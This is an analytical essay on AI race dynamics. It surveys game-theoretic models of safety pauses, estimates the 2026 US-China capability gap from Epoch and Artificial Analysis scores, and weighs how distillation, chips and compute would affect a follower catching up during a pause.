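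The distance to the prize also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race of many rounds in which safe teams use extra resources and advance more slowly, while unsafe teams risk a setback. When the prize is near, teams that ignore safety win. When it is distant, teams can also be more careful than is good for society. If powerful AI is close, a leader therefore faces the most pressure just when the AI Futures Project advises it to use its lead for safety.

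### Do more rivals make the race worse?

In most of these models, closer or more numerous rivals reduce the leader's room to pause for safety, though for different reasons. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

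The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms have enough for safety as well as speed. This complicates the case for holding rivals back by restricting their computing power, but it doesn't settle the question of export controls, which take resources from one country's developers and not another's.

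The effect of a new rival also depends on how much it prioritizes safety. The three economists find that a government-backed project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome, partly because private competitors respond by being more careful. Likewise, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. A national follower with a credible commitment to safety might therefore improve the outcome by joining the race.

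Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three equal labs, each choosing how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but arriving first brings a larger share of a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down by less than the rule requires, and the benefit is much smaller than if all three followed it.

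The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at that speed. The model therefore assumes that labs are racing this fast and shows how much of the hurry comes from wanting to be first. At the assumed speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others can explain why a lab would turn down a reduction of up to 0.75 points, so the contest for the prize has to explain the rest.

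In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided that the total hazard for a given research effort doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, each may become more careful as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but more likely to cause a catastrophe for everyone, and that risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A single developer would choose a safe level. The danger is greatest with two developers and falls as more join, because a small gain in strength is less likely to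 beat a large field, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others it kills.

Under Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium falls from 6.7% with two players to 6.1% with three and 3.9% with six. These figures assume that every player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and that strength matters moderately (a value of 3 for the model's responsiveness parameter). An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and maximum recklessness by every player is always an equilibrium too.

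But the player who most wants to win sets the level of caution for all of them. The others gain nothing by being more careful than that player, whose technology already puts them at risk, and extra caution would weaken them in the contest. If the third player values winning at half of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the risk with three players is 22%. Adding one eager player therefore raises the risk far more than the larger number of players lowers it.

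The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, is an extreme example of somebody who wouldn't race. When he first heard that a bomb might set off the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. In Polborn's terms, he gave winning a value of zero. But even Compton accepted some risk, since he later let the work continue after calculations put the chance at slightly under three in a million.

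Polborn's players all start with equal capabilities, and Gan's labs are also equal, so these models cover only the number of rivals level with the leader. They give little reason to worry about the number of followers that are years behind.

### Does a follower far behind give up or gamble?

In the 2013 model, a leader that is far enough ahead is free to be completely safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar in the history of nuclear weapons. They note that Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but didn't, and attribute this partly to a gap so wide and well known that a race would have been futile. They add that some weak countries, such as North Korea, will enter a race anyway if enmity is high enough.

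A follower may also decide that recklessness is its only chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in a model by Stafford and others, a larger gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe a case in which the leader pauses and the follower gambles. Two states each choose whether to pause for safety or to race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% chance of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very costly. With a wider gap there is a range of costs for which the leader pauses, because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If the cost is high enough, both pause. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life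 Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.)

In that middle range, the leader uses its lead to be careful, as defenders of a lead hope. The world still isn't safe, because the follower sometimes wins after taking few precautions. A longer lead makes the leader more careful and the follower's gamble less likely to pay off, but it may also be the reason the follower gambles.

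Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can discourage its rivals from competing dangerously, but that subsidising one that is only somewhat more productive or careful can often do harm. By that logic, if a government wants its own developers to have time for safety, a weak attempt to extend their lead might be worse than none.

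### What if being caught isn't losing?

The models so far have a finishing line or a prize for arriving first, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has neither. Two firms can each develop their capability at any speed from zero to a maximum, and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the results might also apply to the US and China.

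When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and permanent racing isn't an equilibrium. When the risk is intermediate, both outcomes are possible, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

In one of their examples, the leader's capability is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival's. Racing from the start gives the leader a payoff of 0.345, in units of its initial profits. If it instead slows to the pace of safety research and lets the follower catch up, its payoff works out at about 0.370 if the follower then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. The follower is equally close in both cases, but slowing down is better for the leader than racing only if the follower also slows down.

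In the same example with a longer lead of 0.5, slowing down at once is worth only about 0.337 to the leader, even when the follower would slow down after catching up, so the leader won't do it. The leader has a more valuable position to give up, and it must wait longer for the follower to catch up and slow down too. A closer follower therefore makes this leader more willing to slow down, the reverse of the 2013 model's result. The reversal requires both that the leader find a tie acceptable and that it expect the follower to slow down after catching up.

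Information also works differently when rivals can respond to each other over time. It helps because a firm can learn whether its rival is holding back, whereas for Armstrong and colleagues it is dangerous because a team learns that it is in a close race. Suppose a firm's new models stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half the firm's top speed. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. In the two economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), both firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a permanent stop travels too slowly for the rival to copy it in time.

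### One careless developer may be enough

A developer can cause a disaster without winning anything. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everybody. Each takes it only if they judge it to be good overall, but their judgements contain errors. A harmful action will still happen if even one of them is too optimistic, and this becomes more likely as the number of people who could act grows.

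If each developer with a dangerous model independently has a 5% chance of releasing it recklessly, the chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.95^*n*. This chance is 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 26% with six. If a leader pauses long enough for two followers to reach the same capability, the risk rises from 5% to 14%, even if the followers are just as careful as the leader.

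Real developers' decisions are correlated, because they use similar methods and tests and may all miss the same fault. If they always made the same decision, the overall risk would be 5% however many there were. If about half of each developer's 5% risk came from a shared cause and the rest from its own mistakes, the overall risk would be about 10% with three developers and 17% with six.

Correlation between developers' failures helps less if every reckless release adds to the damage. Six developers who each have a 5% chance of a reckless release will make 0.3 such releases on average, whether or not their failures are correlated. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one developer fails, but if one does, others are more likely to fail too. It substantially reduces the expected harm only if one release would do nearly all the damage.

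The arithmetic is the same for domestic and foreign developers, but a government can forbid only its own companies to release a model. A follower adds to the risk only once it has the dangerous capability, so one that is three years behind adds nothing until then. A lead gives the world time to prepare while fewer developers can make the mistake.

The 5% is an invented figure, and it could change as developers join. Each developer would be a little more careful in a larger field if Polborn is right, but might hurry more if Gan is right. The calculation also leaves out anything capable developers might do to stop a reckless one.

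### The assumptions that decide the answer

Closer followers do the most damage when a developer that comes second loses everything. In Gan's model, taking away the contest for first place removes more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. That figure depends partly on the order of the calculation. Averaging over the different orders attributes 65% of the difference to the contest, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Even with no contest, developers would take too much risk, because part of the harm falls on others. *The Suicide Region* (2025) likewise concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves have to bear the losses from ruin.

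Several companies now sell similar models, and coming second doesn't put any of them out of business. Many people expect the stakes to be higher between countries, or once AI can improve itself without much help. A leader that believes this will behave as the 2013 model predicts, even if the belief is wrong.

Another assumption in the models is that safety slows development. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the same derivation would give a safety level of 2Δ/*e*, exactly as if the lead had doubled. Close followers limit only the precautions that slow the leader down. Some precautions may not slow it at all, as OpenAI's setbacks suggest, and the leader can take those no matter who is behind it.

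The 2013 model treats each team's capability as independent of the others', so it leaves out the possibility that a follower slows down when the leader stops. If the follower relies on the leader's models and drops to half speed during a pause, each month of the pause takes only half a month off the lead, which is much like halving the progress the leader gives up for safety.

Gan works out an extreme case, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them forward, so each bears all the extra danger it creates. The labs slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. Real labs are less open than this, because they publish late and keep some of their research secret. A follower that copies the leader while keeping its own discoveries secret is even further from Gan's case, and the leader can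 stay ahead of it only by doing new research or hiding what it has.

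## How far behind are the national followers?

The models in the previous section assume a known margin for the leader, but for real developers that margin has to be estimated from tests of released AI models. China's highest-scoring model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released on 23 October. It was six to ten months behind the best released US models, depending on the tests used and how their scores were converted into months.

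### How the scores are made

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses over 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*, a page about an earlier Moonshot model. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

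Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on this index, Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162, 12 points lower, according to a reader who cited Epoch's index in a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) on LessWrong.

Scores like these are estimates. Epoch gave Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, 157.3 points, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in data published around the end of 2025, and 146.5 in September 2026. That 1.9-point rise equals about a month and a half of progress at the usual rate.

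Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses fewer tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a score that averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In some of the most heavily weighted tests, models write reports for simulated office projects with thousands of source files, or change the code of real open-source software. In the main coding test, a model gets no credit for a task if its work fails even one essential check.

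Fable 5.2 scores 65 on this index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place, scores 47, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"). The same model ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more secret questions to the index in late October. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it tests whether a model can do long, difficult work on its own. The secret questions probably also make it fairer, since a developer can tune its model to published ones and look closer to the frontier than it is.

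But even on harder tests, not every US company is ahead. On sudo L7, a test of software engineering judgement that appears alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 50.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 31.1%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 16.7%, slightly above Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, which each score 16.1%.

On some other measures, the two countries look almost level. Arena ratings come from people who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Futurism quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the US lead on Arena at 2.7% in March. A percentage lead means little because the ratings have no natural zero. If the top rating was about 1,500, a 2.7% lead was about 40 points, and people would have preferred the US model's answer about 56% of the time. Two models can be this close in short chats even if one is much better at tasks that take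 a week.

### From points to months

Since September 2024, the record on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch calculates this figure by fitting a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. At that rate, the record takes a little over ten months to rise 12 points.

One can instead look up when a US model first scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reader who reported Kimi's score names GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April, exactly six months before Kimi. (This depends on rounding. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 points in September, so if Kimi's exact score is slightly higher, the first US model to match it was Claude Fable 5 in June, and the lag was four and a half months.)

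The methods disagree because US models have lately improved much faster than 14 points a year. The record rose 12 points in the 200 days between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Fable 5.2 in November, or about 22 points a year. 祁 cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is quite uncertain, but METR thinks the likely reason for the faster improvement is Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research.

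A lead in months is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. By that measure, the US lead was about six and a half months when Fable 5.2 came out. The ten-month figure is instead an estimate of how long Chinese developers would need to reach 174 points if US models stopped improving and Chinese models gained 14 points a year.

Another Epoch AI comparison has the same discrepancy. In the first months of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would equal nearly seven months.

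Most other estimates fall between six and ten months. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the US lead at six to nine months in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that it could be up to nine months. In the spring, AEI, a Washington think tank, quoted Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute as saying that people generally considered China about seven months behind. The gap in Epoch AI's data from 2023 to the end of 2025 also averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14. Some of these people may well have taken their figures from Epoch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

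### How the gap moved in 2026

The table shows the results of both methods on six dates. The scores up to July come from Epoch's data of 1 September, and the November scores come from later updates.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Gap in points | Gap at 14 points a year | Time since a US model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 6.6 | 5.6 months | 7.5 months |
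| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 6.9 | 5.9 months | 5.7 months |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 8.2 | 7.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 8 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (162) | GPT-6 Astra (169) | 7 | 6.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (162) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | 12 | 10.3 months | 6.6 months |

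The gap was narrowest when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and some people thought it had almost closed. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave this some support. Kimi K3 came third with 57 points, three behind the top model and one ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier.

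Moonshot AI was more modest, acknowledging in *Kimi K3* that its model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Even on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30.

By November the lead had grown again, but part of the increase comes from when the gap was measured. The gap is narrowest just after a Chinese release, as in July, and widest just after an American one, as in November. Measured on each model's release day, the lag grew from 4.4 months for Kimi K3 to six months for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

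A single release can also change one measure a lot and the other hardly at all. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the score gap, converted to time at 14 points a year, grew overnight from six months to more than ten, although nothing had changed in China. The time since a US model first scored as high as Kimi grew by one day. A leader that planned a pause using the first measure would have given itself four extra months.

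RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match US models that year, but at the end of the year the best Chinese model was more than seven months behind. The scenario *AI 2027*, also published in 2025, came closer. It predicted that the best Chinese developer would be about six months behind in mid-2026.

### What unreleased models hide

All these figures compare release dates, and a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. If US companies spent three months testing a finished model and Chinese companies spent one, a lag of six and a half months between releases would mean a lag of eight and a half months between finished models. If US companies test for longer as part of pacing, China will appear to catch up even if its developers are no faster than before.

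*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that in early November a research system proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing with the help of an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days after the report. If that was the model used in the proof, the public record was only slightly out of date, but if the model used was stronger, the true lead over China was longer than any published figure.

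Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. Moonshot and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, depend on publicity and release often, so they may have fewer unreleased models than Anthropic and OpenAI, but this is a guess. A secret state project wouldn't appear on any leaderboard. The published gap is therefore a better guide to the difference between companies' products than to how long a government could safely halt development.

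### The nearest rival is at home

Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it on its capabilities index. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, three points behind Fable 5.2. Less than two weeks before Fable 5.2 came out, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 28 October.

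The leader's margin over its nearest domestic rival is therefore close to zero. OpenAI limits Anthropic's room to pause long before Moonshot does, and Anthropic limits OpenAI's in the same way. If Anthropic alone paused for six months, OpenAI would probably pass it within weeks, while Moonshot, progressing at the recent US pace, would only just catch up by the end. In the formal models, too, the nearest rival usually determines how much room the leader has, unless a more distant rival has much more to fear from the leader's victory.

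The leading US companies can use their six-month lead over China for a pause only if they stop together. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of about a month wouldn't risk the lead, so its first phase needs an agreement only between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Given the measured gap, he is right that a month wouldn't risk the lead, but the three companies might not agree to slow down.

A pause agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic might also have to include other US companies. On 1 September, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored higher than China's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3 had 157.3 points, while Google's best model had 157.1, xAI's 156.2 and Meta's 155.2. These differences are well within the margin of error. If OpenAI and Anthropic had paused together that day, three US companies would have been about as close behind them as China was. Google has since caught up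 with the leaders, which makes an agreement without it even less useful.

### Is any other country close?

The strongest national developer outside the US and China in Epoch's September data is France's Mistral AI. Its best model in that data, Mistral Medium 3.5, came out in April 2026 and scores 142.5, a level OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier, in December 2024. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, scores 142.4. Unless Mistral has released a much better model since, it is now nearly two years behind and would have to advance almost four times as fast as the US companies did to catch up during a six-month pause.

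The United Arab Emirates was closer in 2023. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B that September, with a score of 111.7, when GPT-4 had 126.2. The newest Falcon model in Epoch's data dates from May 2024 and scores only 109.1. (It is also much smaller.)

Epoch's data include no South Korean or Indian models. Their absence doesn't show that they perform poorly, and both governments support national AI programmes. But testers would quickly evaluate a model near the frontier, as they did with Kimi K3, so neither country is likely to have released one.

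The European Union's plans are mostly about computing power. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned to build seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. These may help European developers later, but they are still only planned and so have no effect on a pause that starts this winter.

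None of these countries qualifies as a credible follower. They are too far behind to catch up during a pause of plausible length, and they get most of their advanced AI chips from US companies, so the US government could restrict their supply. China's developers are the only national followers close enough to matter in a pause of several months.

Moonshot lets anyone download its Kimi K3 model, so a French or Indian company with enough chips could run and build on a model that was only four months behind the US frontier in July. That puts dangerous abilities within reach of more countries. But the company would still have to improve the model without the leaders' computing power, and if Moonshot stopped publishing, the company would have no newer model to start from.

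### The missile gap

In the missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the US built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares this to AI and argues that people who expect China to win if the US slows down misread "Beijing's capabilities".

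The comparison isn't exact, because Americans in 1960 thought they were behind, while most people who worry about AI today think China is close behind. China's developers also really are within a year of the frontier, which people can check by using their models. A lead of six or seven months supports Vagle's conclusion if the pause is short, but it doesn't settle what would happen if the US stopped for a year.

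But a mistaken belief can affect policy in the same way. In July, a government that believed the lead was a few weeks would have ruled out a two-month pause, while one that relied on Epoch's index would have thought it had about four months. According to Chow, US officials were debating that month how tightly to control access to US models and whether to restrict Chinese ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." In the spring, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* had already assumed that China had nearly caught up, and urged policymakers to respond. In Epoch's data, the best Chinese models of April and May were about as good as the best US models of the previous November and December.

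Better information may come too late to undo a decision. By the end of 1961 the US government knew that the Soviet Union was not ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles over the following years.

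## Would followers catch up while the leader paused?

The gap of about six months exists while developers in both countries are working at full speed. A government considering a pause needs to know how long the gap would last after its own developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, where they separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US. If the US contribution is large, a US pause would slow Chinese developers too.

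### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a hypothetical leader is eight months ahead of a follower moving at the same speed. The catch-up time is the lead divided by the difference between their speeds, so the follower would catch up in eight months if the leader stopped and in 16 months if the leader slowed to half speed.

Now suppose that 30% of the follower's speed comes from the leader's progress and changes in proportion to it. If the leader stops, the follower continues at 70% of its old speed and closes the 8-month gap in about 11 months (8/0.7). If the leader runs at half speed, the follower loses only half of that 30% and continues at 85% of its old speed. The gap then shrinks by 0.35 months each month (0.85 − 0.5) and closes in about 23 months.

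With *L* for the lead and *p* for the leader's remaining speed, as before, and *d* for the share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader, the catch-up time is

*L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)).

These are illustrative results for an eight-month lead:

| Share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader | Leader stops | Leader at half speed | Leader at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
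| None | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 30% | 11 months | 23 months | 46 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
| 70% | 27 months | 53 months | 107 months |

A leader that works at half speed for 16 months gives up eight months of progress, the same as one that stops for eight months. The progress a leader can give up before the follower catches up is *L*/(1 − *d*), whatever pace it chooses. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the same delay over a longer period, which may suit safety researchers better because they get newer models to study along the way.

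Nobody has measured the real share, but the AI Futures Project's guess that China would take about a year to catch up implies that it is between a third and two thirds. *America First* suggests tracking how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of US models.

The table also assumes that the leader's help ends as soon as the leader stops, but it might last longer. A follower eight months behind could learn from eight months' worth of the leader's existing models and methods, and continue at nearly full speed until it had used them up. It would then draw level after eight months, and only afterwards slow to 0.7 of its old speed. Dependence on the leader therefore does more to keep a follower from pulling ahead than to keep it from catching up. So with a 30% share, a full stop gives the leader between eight and 11 months, and half speed gives it between 16 and 23.

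### How US progress reaches China

Distillation is the best-known way for followers to learn from the leader. Published methods are another, since Chinese developers use algorithms that Americans discovered. But according to *America First*, Chinese developers also pioneered several techniques that are now central to US models, so a US developer that restarts after a pause could learn from what China had published in the meantime.

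Some methods spread without being published. tilmanr and Schaeffer list espionage and researchers who return to China with what they learned abroad. They also mention that Chinese developers buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, used to train models. Chinese engineers can also use US models as research assistants, much as engineers at the US companies do.

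Chinese developers can smuggle chips into China or rent them abroad. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator that rents computing on Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked into whether its chips reached China itself, and Megaspeed denies that they did.

Unlike the other channels, chips would keep helping Chinese developers as much as before during a pause. If US developers stopped training new models, Nvidia would still release better chips, and Chinese developers would benefit from as many as they could get. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that the US approve only chips that match what China already makes in commercial quantities, so that Chinese developers don't gain automatically from US chip design. Without such a rule, China could owe much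 of its progress to American technology and still lose little of it during an American pause. The share *d* in the formula covers only the help that would fade.

### How much does distillation explain?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running large numbers of queries through its Claude models from fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a US think tank's report, gives the counts along with those for Alibaba, which Anthropic added in June:

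| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |

Alibaba's exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 a day through almost 25,000 accounts. Many users of such accounts connect through "transfer stations", relay services that hide their identity and location. SCSP points out that these are one company's allegations, that they cover different periods, and that relay customers aren't necessarily distilling anything.

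Government officials have made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the government was finding watermarks of US models in many Chinese ones.

Fedasiuk (2026), who quotes both men in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, doubts that copying explains very much of Chinese developers' progress. He accepts that distillation helps them get reasoning started in their models, but he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on swarms of agents as homegrown. He concludes that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

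R1 matters to this question because the US lead over China was so small when DeepSeek released it. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the US was about 26 points ahead in September 2023, three points ahead when R1 came out in January 2025, and nine points ahead that November. If Fedasiuk is right about R1, China came closest to the US with a model whose main advance came from DeepSeek's own engineers.

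Anthropic's counts don't match the quality of the models either. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, yet it made the best Chinese model at the end of 2025. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, but Moonshot's models are better. This is only weak evidence against distillation, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and the same companies may also have queried OpenAI's or Google's models. Training on a few well-chosen answers may also improve a model more than training on millions of carelessly chosen ones.

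This evidence doesn't establish that the share is 30% or any other figure. SCSP says that benchmark scores can't separate homegrown progress from gains due to distillation. But a share of zero is hard to believe when companies go to so much trouble to get the data. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which it probably wouldn't have done if the previous model had been just as useful.

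### Withholding models and halting development

How much a pause slows a follower depends on what the leader actually stops. The two columns below take the cases separately.

| Channel | US developers withhold new models but keep working | US developers stop work but keep selling existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Followers can copy only older models | Continues until followers match the models on sale |
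| Published methods | Continue if the companies keep publishing | Old methods remain useful, but few new ones appear |
| Stolen secrets | Thieves can take the newest work | Thieves can take existing work and nothing newer |
| Foreign chips | No change | No change |
| US models as research assistants | Stay at the level of the last release | Stay at the level of the last release |

Suppose the invented leader again starts eight months ahead, and the follower's whole 30% comes through released models. If the leader withholds new models for six months but keeps working, its lead can grow to almost ten months. If it stops work for six months but leaves its best models on sale, the follower may keep its full speed and cut the lead to two months. If it also withdraws those models, the follower drops to 70% of its full speed, and the lead is still nearly four months at the end.

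Withdrawing models would cost a company most of its revenue, so few would do it willingly. In the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, companies would instead spend all their compute serving customers, which would give followers plenty of access to the best models on sale. The companies would also have to get much better at spotting fraudulent accounts.

Even then, distillation may not be easy to stop. tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out partly because they consider it more fixable than the other channels. But Fedasiuk thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer who can see a model's answers can use them as training data. He would instead impose sanctions on developers that commit fraud on an industrial scale. This might make distillation slower and more expensive, which would be enough for the arithmetic to hold.

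### The lead in compute

China's own research would continue in any case, and its speed depends heavily on compute. Estimates of the US advantage differ:

| Source | US compute relative to China's |
|---|---|
| RAND, May 2025 | 6.4 to 1 (77% against 12% of the total) |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | About 7 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | About 9 to 1 |

Two undated estimates fall on either side of these figures. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one and describes the advantage as growing.

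Parrack builds his case for pacing on this advantage. National totals overstate it, because research depends on how much compute a single developer has. He estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute lets a developer run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two developers' models are equally capable. Those figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.87.

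The ratio may be larger for some pairs of companies. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. By the square-root rule, ten times the compute would make research about 3.2 times as fast.

Parrack concludes that a US developer could use up some of its lead on safety and security, and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. On his figures, that fraction is 1/3.5, or 29%. If the developer used twice as much compute on research as its Chinese counterpart, or 57% of its total, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow again. It could put the remaining 43% into safety and security.

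The US would also be able to run far more AI. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, Parrack expects the US to have about nine times as many AI workers, which he thinks is enough to field several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else. (That allows for one US research effort. If three companies each matched China's, the figure would be 15.)

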